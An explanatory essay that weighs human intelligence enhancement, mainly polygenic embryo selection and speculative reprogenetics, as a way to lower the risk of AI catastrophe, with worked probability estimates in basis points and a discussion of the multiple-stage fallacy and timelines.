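# Human intelligence enhancement and AI catastrophe: decisive prevention or a small reduction in risk

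## What is the argument that smarter humans could prevent an AI catastrophe?

Human intelligence enhancement is any method that makes living or future people markedly more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Some of the people who worry most about artificial intelligence see it as a defence, because much cleverer researchers might be able to make advanced AI safe if today's cannot. Proposed methods range from choosing among embryos, which a handful of companies already sell, to rewiring adult brains, which nobody can yet do. Most of the attention goes to reprogenetics, the genetic and reproductive technology that lets parents choose among or alter their future children's genes.

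An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, caused by AI. On the view examined, it begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI able to match or exceed people across cognitive work and take control from them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises rounds of philanthropic grants, cites a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement's signatories include chief executives of major AI companies and the most highly cited researchers in the field.

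### Why people as they are might not be enough

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue goals that people would endorse, and to keep pursuing them once it is too capable for anyone to correct. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on this problem for about a decade, much of that time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and became convinced that the field is nowhere near solving it in time. He now works on reprogenetics through the Berkeley Genomics Project. His *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written under the name TsviBT, makes the fullest case for enhancement as a remedy ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, another name for enhancement).

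His central claim is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but helping the patient takes knowledge of where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. He thinks the gap is even wider with AGI because alignment is a one-shot problem. People who only want to build a powerful system can learn from failed attempts, but those who need it to be safe get no second attempt if the first one kills everybody. They have to work out the answer beforehand, through theory and foresight, which requires new ideas and the intelligence to produce them. If he is right, extra intelligence does more to make AGI safe than to make it dangerous.

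The argument depends heavily on the claim that the problem is "one-shot". If lessons from the failures of weaker AI systems still hold for stronger ones, ordinary researchers can learn by trial and error, and there is less need for extraordinary minds.

TsviBT also describes ways enhancement could help without anyone solving alignment. A world with millions of geniuses already curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AGI. Smarter AI researchers might see the danger and stop. Many obviously brilliant people warning against AGI would also be harder to dismiss than today's critics. He then applies the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity stupider would lower the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the current level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it probably helps. He grants that this is not proof, and the argument doesn't show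 how large the benefit would be.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT sets the goal for intelligence enhancement at many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of about 205 on the usual scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points. Roughly one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so there is probably no such person among the some eight billion alive today.

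### The methods and their state in 2026

Embryo selection is the only one of the genetic methods on sale. In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and transfers an embryo to the womb. With embryo selection, a company first reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, which is a sum over a very large number of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in large population samples. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes three of the sellers. Orchid scores only health risks, Herasight also scores height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour, acne and left-handedness. The service costs up to $50,000, plus thousands more for the IVF. By May 2026 the companies reported hundreds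 of prospective parents as clients and dozens, possibly hundreds, of births.

Parents get far fewer IQ points for this money than the advertised figure suggests. In September 2026 Nucleus published a model with an expected spread of 14.3 points among ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that this is the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Parents who would otherwise have taken an average embryo gain only about half of it, 7.2 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, on the sceptical blog The Infinitesimal, simulates 100,000 families and puts the ceiling at about 6 points from ten embryos, on assumptions chosen to favour the technology. A 2019 paper in *Cell*, cited in Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*, estimated a gain of three points.

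All three are calculations, and none is based on tests of children whose parents selected them this way. Nucleus checked its model against about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British research database, and the model accounted for about 19% of the variation in cognitive scores. Siblings are the right comparison because parents are choosing between potential siblings. A score can predict well across a whole population by picking up differences between families, but those differences don't help parents choose among their own embryos. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* attributes about half of the predictive power of such scores to differences between families.

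Professional opinion of polygenic embryo screening has so far been unfavorable. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The company will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine holds that polygenic screening is not ready to be a clinical service. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, the bioethicist Ishii (2026) urges policymakers to consider prohibiting it, with a possible later exception for serious late-onset diseases.

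Even if the company's model is right, selection would have diminishing returns. Nucleus's figures imply a gain of 5.4 points from five embryos and 7.2 from ten, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a thousand embryos would give only about 15. A thousand is currently out of reach because each IVF cycle yields a limited number of embryos. *In vitro* gametogenesis, which means growing eggs or sperm from stem cells or ordinary body cells, would lift that limit. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* lists it as a priority for the industry, but it is not yet available.

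TsviBT wants a still larger increase, of seven standard deviations. One proposal is iterated meiotic selection, which would put cells in a dish through the gene-shuffling division that normally produces eggs and sperm, keep those with the best genetic scores for IQ, combine them and repeat, with no child born in between. He reasons that published scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is above one third (the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35). Raising a genome's score to ten standard deviations above average would then raise expected IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has observed them. Even then, 50 points is less than half of his goal, so he would be relying on scores that predict IQ better or on the luckiest few among a great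 many such children.

The main obstacle is that biologists do not fully understand how to give a laboratory-made cell the pattern of chemical marks on its DNA that a healthy child needs. Eggs and sperm carry these marks, which help control which genes are active in the embryo.

Gene editing changes the DNA itself, usually with the molecular tool CRISPR. Scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage in research, as Tangermann (2026) reported in June in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Editing for intelligence is much harder than repairing one faulty gene, because thousands of variants each have a very small effect. The United States has also had a de facto ban on embryo editing since 2016.

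The remaining proposals would enhance adults, which avoids the wait for a child to grow up. One is to deliver gene editors into the cells of a living brain. Delivery is unsolved, editors damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so TsviBT's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations. Another is to link brain regions, or two people's brains, through implanted electrodes. Present implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, while he thinks a major effect would probably require more than a million, and the electrodes kill more neurons than they record. A third is to move adult brain cells back towards a more childlike state. TsviBT reviewed the field again in April 2026 in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026). He knew of no work on this third idea that aimed high enough, and he was still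 sceptical that editing adult brains could have large effects.

The product available in 2026 might add a few IQ points to a small number of babies. Researchers would still have to solve a set of problems before they could produce people as intelligent as the argument requires.

### Who makes the case, who pays and who objects

TsviBT credits the idea largely to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has suggested enhancement as a main way to avoid catastrophe if someone first delays AGI. Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds a similar view. The pseudonymous writer GeneSmith has made the technical case for gene editing, at first in adults. The Berkeley Genomics Project tries to speed up neglected work that falls between what companies already sell and what remains speculative. In an appeal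 for donations, TsviBT presents reprogenetics as a way to reduce disease and as one of the top few priorities for lowering the risk from AI.

Funding for the stronger ambition is modest. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an estimated $2–4 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By comparison, Nucleus Genomics alone has raised more than $32 million, according to its *Nucleus Upgrades Preview, The First True Glimpse of Your Future Child*. The fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November, and TsviBT is one of the recommenders, though without the final say. The fund's organisers describe enhancement as a way for humans to keep pace with AI economically and ecologically, which is more about competing with AI than aligning it.

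*New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) put the proposal to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and several readers rejected it. Riccardo Zucco objected that a child born now will not be doing research for 20 to 25 years and that AGI may arrive sooner, so Zucco would work on alignment directly and keep enhancement as a secondary hedge. TsviBT replied that 15 to 20 years is more accurate for a prodigy, that nobody should be very confident AGI will come within 15, and that the mere prospect of human genius weakens the case for gambling on machines. The shorter estimate helps little, because an embryo that parents select at the end of 2026 will not turn twenty until 2047.

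Other readers objected to the project itself. The commenter huw wrote that reopening discussion of any form of eugenics drives away people from groups that have suffered under it and damages the movement's work in poorer countries. Another commenter, titotal, accepted that TsviBT wants no coercion or racism, but pointed out that voters or dictators will decide how to use the technology once it exists. Societies that come to see some people as genetically inferior, titotal added, have treated them atrociously. TsviBT answers that reprogenetics should be cheap, open to all, and left to individual couples to use if they choose, and he opposes paying some kinds of people to have children and others not to.

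### A seat belt or the end of smallpox

Seat belts lower the chance that a crash will kill the wearer, and people consider them useful even though some wearers still die on the roads. The smallpox campaign aimed instead to eradicate the disease, and when it succeeded, routine vaccination could stop.

Human intelligence enhancement can be viewed as decisive, meaning that it either averts an AI catastrophe or achieves nothing, or as marginal, meaning that its effect is the difference it makes to the probability of catastrophe, however small. TsviBT has written about it in both ways. In his essay on methods, he describes creating people who can navigate the arrival of AGI as "the only way forward for humanity". In his 2026 post, he estimates that getting strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 lowers existential risk by "a percentage point or something".

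The second style measures the reduction against a baseline risk, which is the probability of AI catastrophe if the enhancement programme does not go ahead. If the baseline is 20% and the programme would lower the risk to 19%, the risk falls by one percentage point, or by 5% in relative terms. Writers who confuse the two can make the same effect look five times bigger or smaller. Smaller differences can be given in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 1 in 10,000. TsviBT's rough guess comes to 100 basis points. The programme cannot reduce the risk by more than the baseline, so someone who puts the baseline at 0.5% can credit enhancement with at most 50 basis points.

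How much does the estimate of what enhancement could do change if we expect it to reduce the risk of catastrophe slightly rather than prevent catastrophe decisively? And if the effect is small, could it still justify overriding anyone's rights, such as a parent's right to refuse? TsviBT does not propose overriding rights, but a person who believed that enhancement was the only way to save humanity might find compulsion hard to rule out. It is far from clear that the same reasoning applies if enhancement would reduce the risk by only a few basis points.

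## What changes when the last step becomes a change in probability?

In an online discussion of genetic enhancement as an answer to the alignment problem, one supporter described it as a life plan and gave it a 20–30% chance of having a major impact. Four conditions would all have to hold:

- Researchers develop technology that can change human traits by a meaningful amount.
- A large enough group of parents uses it.
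- The traits those parents choose do more to make AI safe than to make it dangerous.
- The children are old enough to do substantial work in AI research before anyone builds AGI.

Call these conditions technology, adoption, direction and timing. The probability that they all hold is a product in which each factor takes the earlier conditions as already met:

P(all four) = P(technology) × P(adoption, given technology) × P(direction, given technology and adoption) × P(timing, given the other three)

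If the four factors were equal, each would have to be about 67% for a combined probability of 20%, or about 74% for 30%. That looks high for timing. The supporter allowed ten years to develop the technology and another thirty for the children to become influential. AGI would then have to arrive no earlier than 2062, which the supporter admitted would require rather slow progress in AI. The founder of a gene-editing start-up has more recently guessed that enhanced children have time to grow up in about 10% of possible futures. Since the plan needs all four conditions to hold, that guess would limit its chance of success to about 10%.

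The list also ends at "a major impact", which could mean anything from one good paper to the survival of the species. An argument about AI catastrophe needs one more step, which in the decisive framing is that the enhanced people prevent the catastrophe.

### What "they avert it" leaves out

A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway, so doctors compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Estimating the effect of enhanced researchers requires the same comparison between outcomes with and without them. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without enhancement at 30% thinks there is a 70% chance that humanity avoids it anyway. In that case, the researchers could do everything their supporters hope for without preventing a catastrophe, because none was coming, yet saying "they avert it" would still credit them with preventing one.

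The phrase also leaves out how enhanced people could help without solving alignment. If alignment proves too hard even for them, they might still work out how to keep a stronger ban on AGI in force, as TsviBT suggests in his *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics. Such a ban could make survival more likely without guaranteeing it.

Both faults disappear if the last factor is the expected fall in the probability of catastrophe:

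Reduction in risk = P(earlier steps hold) × (risk without enhancement − risk with enhancement)

Both risks in the brackets refer to futures in which the earlier steps hold. "Without enhancement" means how those same futures would have gone if the programme had never started. Nobody knows how much the enhanced people would achieve, so the expected fall is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A fall of two percentage points means that about two in every hundred such futures escape a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, not that the catastrophe is milder.

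Suppose, using invented numbers, that the baseline risk of AI catastrophe is 30%. The probabilities for technology, adoption, timing and direction are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, each given the ones before it, so the probability that all four hold is 0.025. If they do, the enhanced people have a 10% chance of complete success, which removes the risk entirely. In the other 90% of cases, they reduce it to 28%.

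| What the estimate counts | Calculation | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| "They avert it" | 0.025 × 0.10 | 25 |
| Complete success, corrected for the baseline | 0.025 × 0.10 × 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Partial help | 0.025 × 0.90 × 0.02 | 4.5 |
| Corrected success plus partial help | 7.5 + 4.5 | 12 |

Correcting for the baseline cuts the estimate from 25 basis points to 7.5, because complete success removes 30 percentage points of risk rather than 100. Including partial help raises it to 12. More than a third of that comes from futures counted as failures in the decisive chain.

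One correction raises the estimate and the other lowers it, so the marginal estimate can also be higher than the decisive one. If partial help cut the risk from 30% to 22%, the total would be 25.5 basis points. A pessimist with a baseline of 90% would get 27 basis points from the original two-point cut, because nearly every complete success would then prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

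The new last factor can't make up for a low chance of reaching the last step. In the example that chance is 0.025, so even if the enhanced people always removed the whole 30% risk, the result would be only 75 basis points. Higher probabilities in the earlier steps could raise the estimate more.

### The earlier steps are matters of degree too

Words like "meaningful" and "large enough" leave a threshold unstated. The supporter with the four conditions estimated that embryo selection could already add about 6 IQ points in ideal circumstances, and that the gain might reach 1.5 standard deviations, or about 22 points, within ten years. To the supporter, that seemed enough for a major effect on AI research. TsviBT's goal is seven standard deviations, or 105 points. The two could agree on the biology and still give "technology" very different probabilities because they use different thresholds.

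A yes-or-no step also counts any effect below its threshold as zero. In the example, adoption falls short half the time. If the few enhanced people in those futures have a tenth of the full effect, and the other probabilities stay the same, they add 1.2 basis points, bringing the total to 13.2. They would add nothing if the task needed some minimum number of exceptional people. Timing also has the opposite problem, because the chain counts researchers who start work two years before AGI as the same success as those who start twenty years before.

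The direction of the effect is the most awkward condition to treat this way. Another participant in the discussion expected enhancement to speed up work on AI capabilities about as much as work on alignment, so the two would cancel out. Enhancement could also speed up capabilities more than alignment, which would make its effect on safety negative, but a failed step counts as zero in the chain.

A fuller calculation would drop the thresholds and divide the future into scenarios that differ in how many people are enhanced, how large their gains are and when AGI arrives. The overall change in risk would be the sum of the estimated changes in each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability. The chain is a shortcut that assigns all the benefit to one scenario. That is tolerable when the other scenarios contribute little, but the chain provides no way to check whether they do.

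### When one step affects another

A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three, because the first bean settles the colour of the rest. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times gives practically zero, but this misapplies the product rule. Once a blue bean has come out, the probability that the next is blue is 1, not one third.

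For enhancement, a pause could affect the later steps in a similar way. A pause is an enforced halt or long delay in the development of more capable AI, and TsviBT considers it the main plausible hope if AGI is close. The *FAQ* says that a pause holds off the danger while people work on a lasting solution, and is wasted if nobody does. If there is only one such solution, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

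A pause would therefore give enhanced children time to grow up, but it would also change the risk they face as adults, and it is hard to know in which direction. The pause might end with no progress on alignment, and the world would then badly need better researchers. Or ordinary researchers and governments might use the time well and leave the enhanced researchers little to do. The next table, whose numbers are also invented, assumes a 50% chance of a long pause.

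| | Long pause | No long pause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that enhanced people grow up in time | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Fall in risk if a pause leaves alignment unsolved | 10 percentage points | 2 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Fall in risk if a pause mostly solves alignment | 2 percentage points | 10 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

Multiplying the averages gives a reduction of 3 percentage points whether a pause leaves alignment unsolved or mostly solves it. The correct figure is 4.6 points in the first case (half of 90% of 10, plus half of 10% of 2) and 1.4 points in the second. The averages are the same in both cases, so estimating them more carefully would not reveal the error.

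The baseline needs the same treatment, because enhanced children can do nothing about a catastrophe that arrives while they are still at school. The 30% in the earlier example must therefore be the risk that remains in futures where they have already grown up, which could be well below the overall risk. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more, but he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Those later arrivals are the cases in which enhancement has had time to work, so someone who shares his views and subtracts the effect of enhancement from 77% is probably using too high a baseline.

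### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each and put his overall chance at 2%. Some months later, when Trump had passed four stages, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied 25%. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky took this as a clear case of a general mistake, in which people split an event into stages, give each a probability and multiply them into a misleadingly small number.

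He describes three errors behind it. When people imagine that the early stages have gone well, they revise their view of the world less than they would if they had watched it happen. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can drive an estimate towards zero by listing more stages.

Soares argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three steps and 1 in 64 for six. He was criticising Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first circulated in 2021), which assigns a probability to each premise of an argument for catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is difficult to give subjective probabilities to imprecisely defined claims. Carlsmith's three-step version came to about 5%. Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95%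 and 95%, and got 77%. When he made quick guesses for the six-step version, he got 69%, eight percentage points lower, even though he was watching for the fallacy.

The same criticism applies to the 12-basis-point example. Three of its four earlier steps have a probability of 0.5, which people tend to write down when they don't know. Raising those three to 0.8 would roughly quadruple the total, to about 49 basis points, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

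Saying that the probabilities are conditional doesn't help much. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this complaint about a recent staged estimate of extinction risk whose author knew of the fallacy and explicitly conditioned each step on the others. Harms illustrates the problem by dividing the next century into years. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think that humanity, having survived until then, is 99% likely to survive superintelligent AI that year. Multiplying a hundred such years gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, based only on a yearly figure that seemed modest.

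*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that staged estimates come out systematically low, mainly because of hidden connections between the steps. A forecaster may apply the same rule of thumb, such as "society gives way to strong incentives", at several stages. If the rule is wrong, the forecaster is wrong at all of them in the same direction. For example, someone who doubts biotechnology in general might give low estimates for both the technology and the adoption of human enhancement. But if the technology works superbly, that general doubt was mistaken, so the estimate for adoption should rise too.

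Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman points out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had left out alternative routes because none seemed likely enough to matter. He agrees that it is hard to imagine several surprises and take full account of them. But he thinks breaking a large uncertain event into steps generally helps, because it makes people think about everything that has to go right. Businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will get through each stage of a sale, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure. He also notes that two failures are weak evidence that a method is fallacious.

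The method works well in sales because a company can count how many customers drop out at each stage and correct its figures the next month. Its success there is less reassuring for enhancement, because nobody has data on how often enhanced children grow up to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Carlsmith offers a more useful defence in his replies to Soares. He says that some arguments really do require many things to happen together, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. The skill is to split an argument into exactly as many separate claims as it contains. If one underlying fact would make several steps likely at once, it should be a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner, with some allowance for his winning even if he wasn't.

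By that standard, the four conditions for enhancement are mostly a fair list. Adult geniuses who work on AI safety require technology, parents willing to use it and enough time. TsviBT's point about the mere prospect of human genius offers a way around the timing condition, but he presumes in his *FAQ* that the effect would not be very large. Yudkowsky's complaint about overlooked routes therefore applies to the chain, but it probably doesn't change the answer much. Underestimating how strongly the steps are correlated is a more serious risk.

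Soares recommends writing the opposite conclusion as a chain too. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and the research culture is competent about safety. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same cautious habits that made catastrophe look unlikely now make survival look unlikely. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three. The exercise is harder for enhancement, because a single broken link is enough to stop enhancement from working, so a sceptic doesn't need a long chain to conclude that it will achieve little.

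Supporters may be tempted into the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely, just as a long list of requirements can make it look too unlikely. For example, an advocate could list ten ways in which enhanced people might help without solving alignment, credit each with one percentage point, and report a ten-point fall in risk. But some of those routes would overlap, since a ban that holds and a public that no longer wants AGI may prevent the same catastrophe. The advocate might also have given each route a point only out of reluctance to give it zero.

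Carlsmith's advice suggests that the first premise should be the date of AGI, including any delay from a pause, with everything else estimated separately for an early date and a late one. That date affects whether enhanced people grow up in time, how long they have to work and how much risk is left for them to remove.

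## How many basis points could earlier enhancement be worth?

A town that finishes its flood wall in 2050 instead of 2055 benefits only if a flood comes in those five years, because either date would be too late for an earlier flood and soon enough for a later one. The value of building faster is the probability that the flood comes between the two dates.

TsviBT's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) applies this reasoning to enhancement. He still refers readers to it for the size of the effect, though in 2026 he called some of its background assumptions "rather questionable".

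### From two dates to a probability

Suppose a plan to prevent catastrophe can start either *a* or *b* years from now, with *a* the sooner, and takes *t* years once it has started. It finishes in year *a + t* or year *b + t*. If F(x) is the probability that catastrophe has come by year x, the probability that it falls between the two finishing dates is F(b + t) − F(a + t). Nobody knows how long the plan will take, so TsviBT averages over the possible lengths, weighting each by its probability density f(t):

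Gain = ∫₀^∞ f(t) × [F(b + t) − F(a + t)] dt

This is the fall in risk from the general formula, for a programme whose only effect is to bring the solution forward.

His simplest example has a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of the next hundred years, so any five-year window contains five percentage points of risk. Starting five years sooner reduces the risk by five points times the probability that the plan finishes within the century. He calls this example implausible. His more realistic one uses a constant hazard rate of 5%, meaning that in any year, if the catastrophe has not happened yet, it has a 5% chance of happening in the next year.

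With a constant hazard rate, earlier years carry more of the risk, because the catastrophe can only happen in a given year if it has not happened before. Seen from today, the probability is 5% for the first year, 4.75% for the second and about 0.4% for the fifty-first. More than half of the total probability falls within the first 14 years.

For the first 20 years after the enhancement method becomes available, the children are growing up and have no chance of solving alignment. They then have to work through ten consecutive stages of research, each taking two years on average. The total research time follows an Erlang distribution. The whole plan takes 40 years on average, with a standard deviation of about six years.

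Take a method that is ready in 10 years rather than 15. If the plan always took exactly 40 years, it would finish in year 50 or year 55, and the gain would be

0.95⁵⁰ − 0.95⁵⁵ = 0.0769 − 0.0595 = 0.0174

or 174 basis points. Letting the length vary raises this to 183, because the luckily quick plans gain more than the slow ones lose. TsviBT reports it as 0.018. His other results are 0.023 for 5 years rather than 10 (the unrounded figure is nearer 0.024), 0.042 for 5 rather than 15, and 0.032 for 10 rather than 20. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that starting *n* years sooner lowers the risk by somewhere between *n*/3 and *n*/2 percentage points.

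He was counting from August 2022, so "5 years" meant 2027. A method as strong as the one he has in mind will not be ready next year, so comparing ten years with fifteen is now more useful. The result is 183 basis points whether the years are counted from 2022 or 2026, because a constant hazard rate is unaffected by anything that happened in between, including four years of progress in AI.

### From 183 basis points to 11

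TsviBT states two assumptions behind the figure of 183. The first is that catastrophe is certain unless the plan succeeds in time. The second is that the plan always works eventually, with a 93% chance of working within 50 years of the method becoming available. He calls the second arguably optimistic, though not crazy, and tells readers to scale the results down for both.

Suppose the baseline risk is 20%. The 5% hazard rate then becomes the yearly chance that AGI arrives, and one arrival in five ends in catastrophe. Suppose also that the plan has a 30% chance of ever working. The gain becomes

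183 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 11 basis points

Neither percentage comes from TsviBT, and other people would choose differently. Someone who puts the baseline at 90% and keeps the 30% would get 49 basis points. But 30% looks generous, since it has to cover technology, adoption and direction, as well as whether alignment can be solved. A 50% chance of each of the first three would leave 12.5%, before accounting for alignment.

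The figure of 11 basis points also depends on bringing the method forward by five years, and TsviBT concedes that a reader might doubt whether anyone could speed up such a plan by that much.

### The hazard rate changes the answer most

The figures below are new calculations, not TsviBT's results. They use his formula with other hazard rates and leave out the two corrections. In every row the method is ready in 10 years rather than 15.

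| Hazard rate | Median wait for catastrophe | Chance it has not come when the earlier plan finishes | Chance it comes in the following five years, if it has not come yet | Gain in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 37% | 9.6% | 353 |
| 3% | 23 years | 22% | 14% | 314 |
| 5% | 14 years | 8.1% | 23% | 183 |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.63% | 41% | 26 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.003% | 67% | 0.2 |

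Each gain is the product of the two percentages before it. A higher hazard rate makes the five-year window more dangerous, which increases the value of finishing before it. But a higher rate also lowers the chance that anyone survives to finish, and over half a century this effect is much stronger. Doubling the rate from 5% to 10% divides the gain by seven, and doubling it again divides the gain by more than a hundred.

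The gain is largest at a hazard rate of about 2%. At lower rates, catastrophe falls within the window less often. Five years of acceleration are therefore worth at most about 353 basis points at any constant hazard rate, or 21 with the 20% baseline and the 30% chance that the plan works. Mixing several constant rates can't raise this maximum, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it.

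Faster research would have a limited effect because the children would still need 20 years to grow up. If each of the ten stages took one year on average instead of two, perhaps because the researchers had better tools, the gain would rise from 183 to 294 basis points at a 5% annual hazard rate, and from 0.2 to 1.1 at 20%. At the 20% rate, there is only about a 1% chance of getting through the children's first 20 years without a catastrophe.

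### Uncertainty about the hazard rate

Few people are certain that the hazard rate is 5%, or any other number. Someone impressed by recent progress might put 85% on a rate of 20% and 15% on a rate of 2%. The gain is then the weighted average of the two rows:

0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 353 = about 53 basis points

Nearly all of the value of earlier enhancement comes from the slow case. The fast case is much more likely but contributes less than a fifth of a basis point.

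Averaging the hazard rates before calculating the gain would be a mistake, because a person with these beliefs expects either a world in which the plan is hopeless or one in which it has a reasonable chance of finishing in time, not a world with a rate in between. The average of the two rates is 17.3%, and a constant rate of 17.3% gives a gain of only 0.8 basis points, more than sixty times too low.

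A forecast for the next couple of decades is therefore a poor guide to the gain. If AGI always brings catastrophe, as assumed before, the 85/15 mixture gives an 89% probability of catastrophe within 20 years and a gain of 53 basis points. A constant hazard rate of about 10.5% gives the same probability but a gain of 21 basis points. Two people could agree on every forecast question they are likely to be asked about the 2030s and still disagree about the gain by more than a factor of two, because they have different beliefs about what happens if AGI has not arrived by 2046.

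In one online discussion, a commenter argued that a two-thirds chance of AGI within 20 years is a weak objection to genetic enhancement. It might cut the expected benefit to a third, the commenter said, and other factors, such as the probability of success, could easily matter more. That is right if AGI takes a very long time in the remaining third of futures. But if AGI is just as likely to arrive in year 21 as in year 19, a third is too high, because the enhanced children will only just have started work.

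Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on planning for AI, recommends the same kind of weighting. It multiplies the probability of each possible date for fully automated AI research by what a person could achieve if that date were correct. Strategies that take a long time to produce results do best if the date is late, and enhancement takes longer than almost any other strategy.

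The note also gives a reason to lower the estimate for the slow case. If AI takes longer, more people will have worked on preventing a takeover and they will know more, so there will probably be less risk left to remove. With a 20% baseline and a 30% chance of success in both cases, the mixture's 53 basis points become 3.2. If the baseline in the slow case were 10%, the 3.2 would fall to about 1.6.

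### Saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50

In his 2026 *FAQ*, TsviBT concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. The 2022 model gives an even more pessimistic result. If the method takes 10 years to develop and the children need 20 more, even the luckiest plan can't finish before year 30, and at a 5% hazard rate, 79% of the probability falls before then.

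He replies that the remaining probability is still worth having. He compares a world saved in 40 years with one saved in 50. At a 5% hazard rate, the difference is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, which he describes as extremely aggressive, it is still about one point. Both figures are correct, and equal 516 and 96 basis points. Multiplying by the same 20% and 30% would reduce them to 31 and 6.

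These numbers look better than those from 2022 because the window is ten years wide instead of five and opens sooner. If the plan still took 40 years on average, we would need a strong enhancement method today to save the world in year 40. A method that arrived in ten years would leave 30 years for everything else. That could be enough if prodigies start contributing at 15 and then solve the problem in another 15 years, but this schedule is more optimistic than the original model's.

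One reader with shorter timelines than TsviBT's, who selected the *FAQ* for wider attention, thought this part of the argument should convince even people who are fairly confident that AGI is close. But the benefit depends heavily on how confident they are. At a hazard rate of 20%, bringing the solution forward from year 50 to year 40 is worth 1.2 basis points before any correction and less than 0.1 afterwards.

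TsviBT objects to putting the probability of AGI within 15 years above 80%. At a constant hazard rate, 80% over 15 years is a little over 10% a year. He thinks current AI systems owe most of their abilities to copying what humans had already worked out, and are still worse than people at learning from few examples and producing good new concepts. He expects that AI will not greatly speed up the most important research, because writing code was never what limited it. He also advises people to "play to your outs", or concentrate on futures where success is still possible, but this advice does not change the arithmetic.

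### What forecasters expected in 2026

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two researchers who disagree about how soon AI will surpass people (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). The more cautious of the two, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, doubts that AI systems with a fixed amount of computing power could improve themselves fast enough to make a decade of progress in months. He gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

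A constant rate of 5% a year fits both of Erdil's numbers, giving a 14% chance within three years and a median in mid-2040. TsviBT called that rate "pretty aggressive" in 2022, but four years later it matches the slower of the two forecasts in the debate.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of the same explosive progress within three years at over 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. A constant chance of about 21% a year, roughly the bottom row of the table, would reach 50% in three years.

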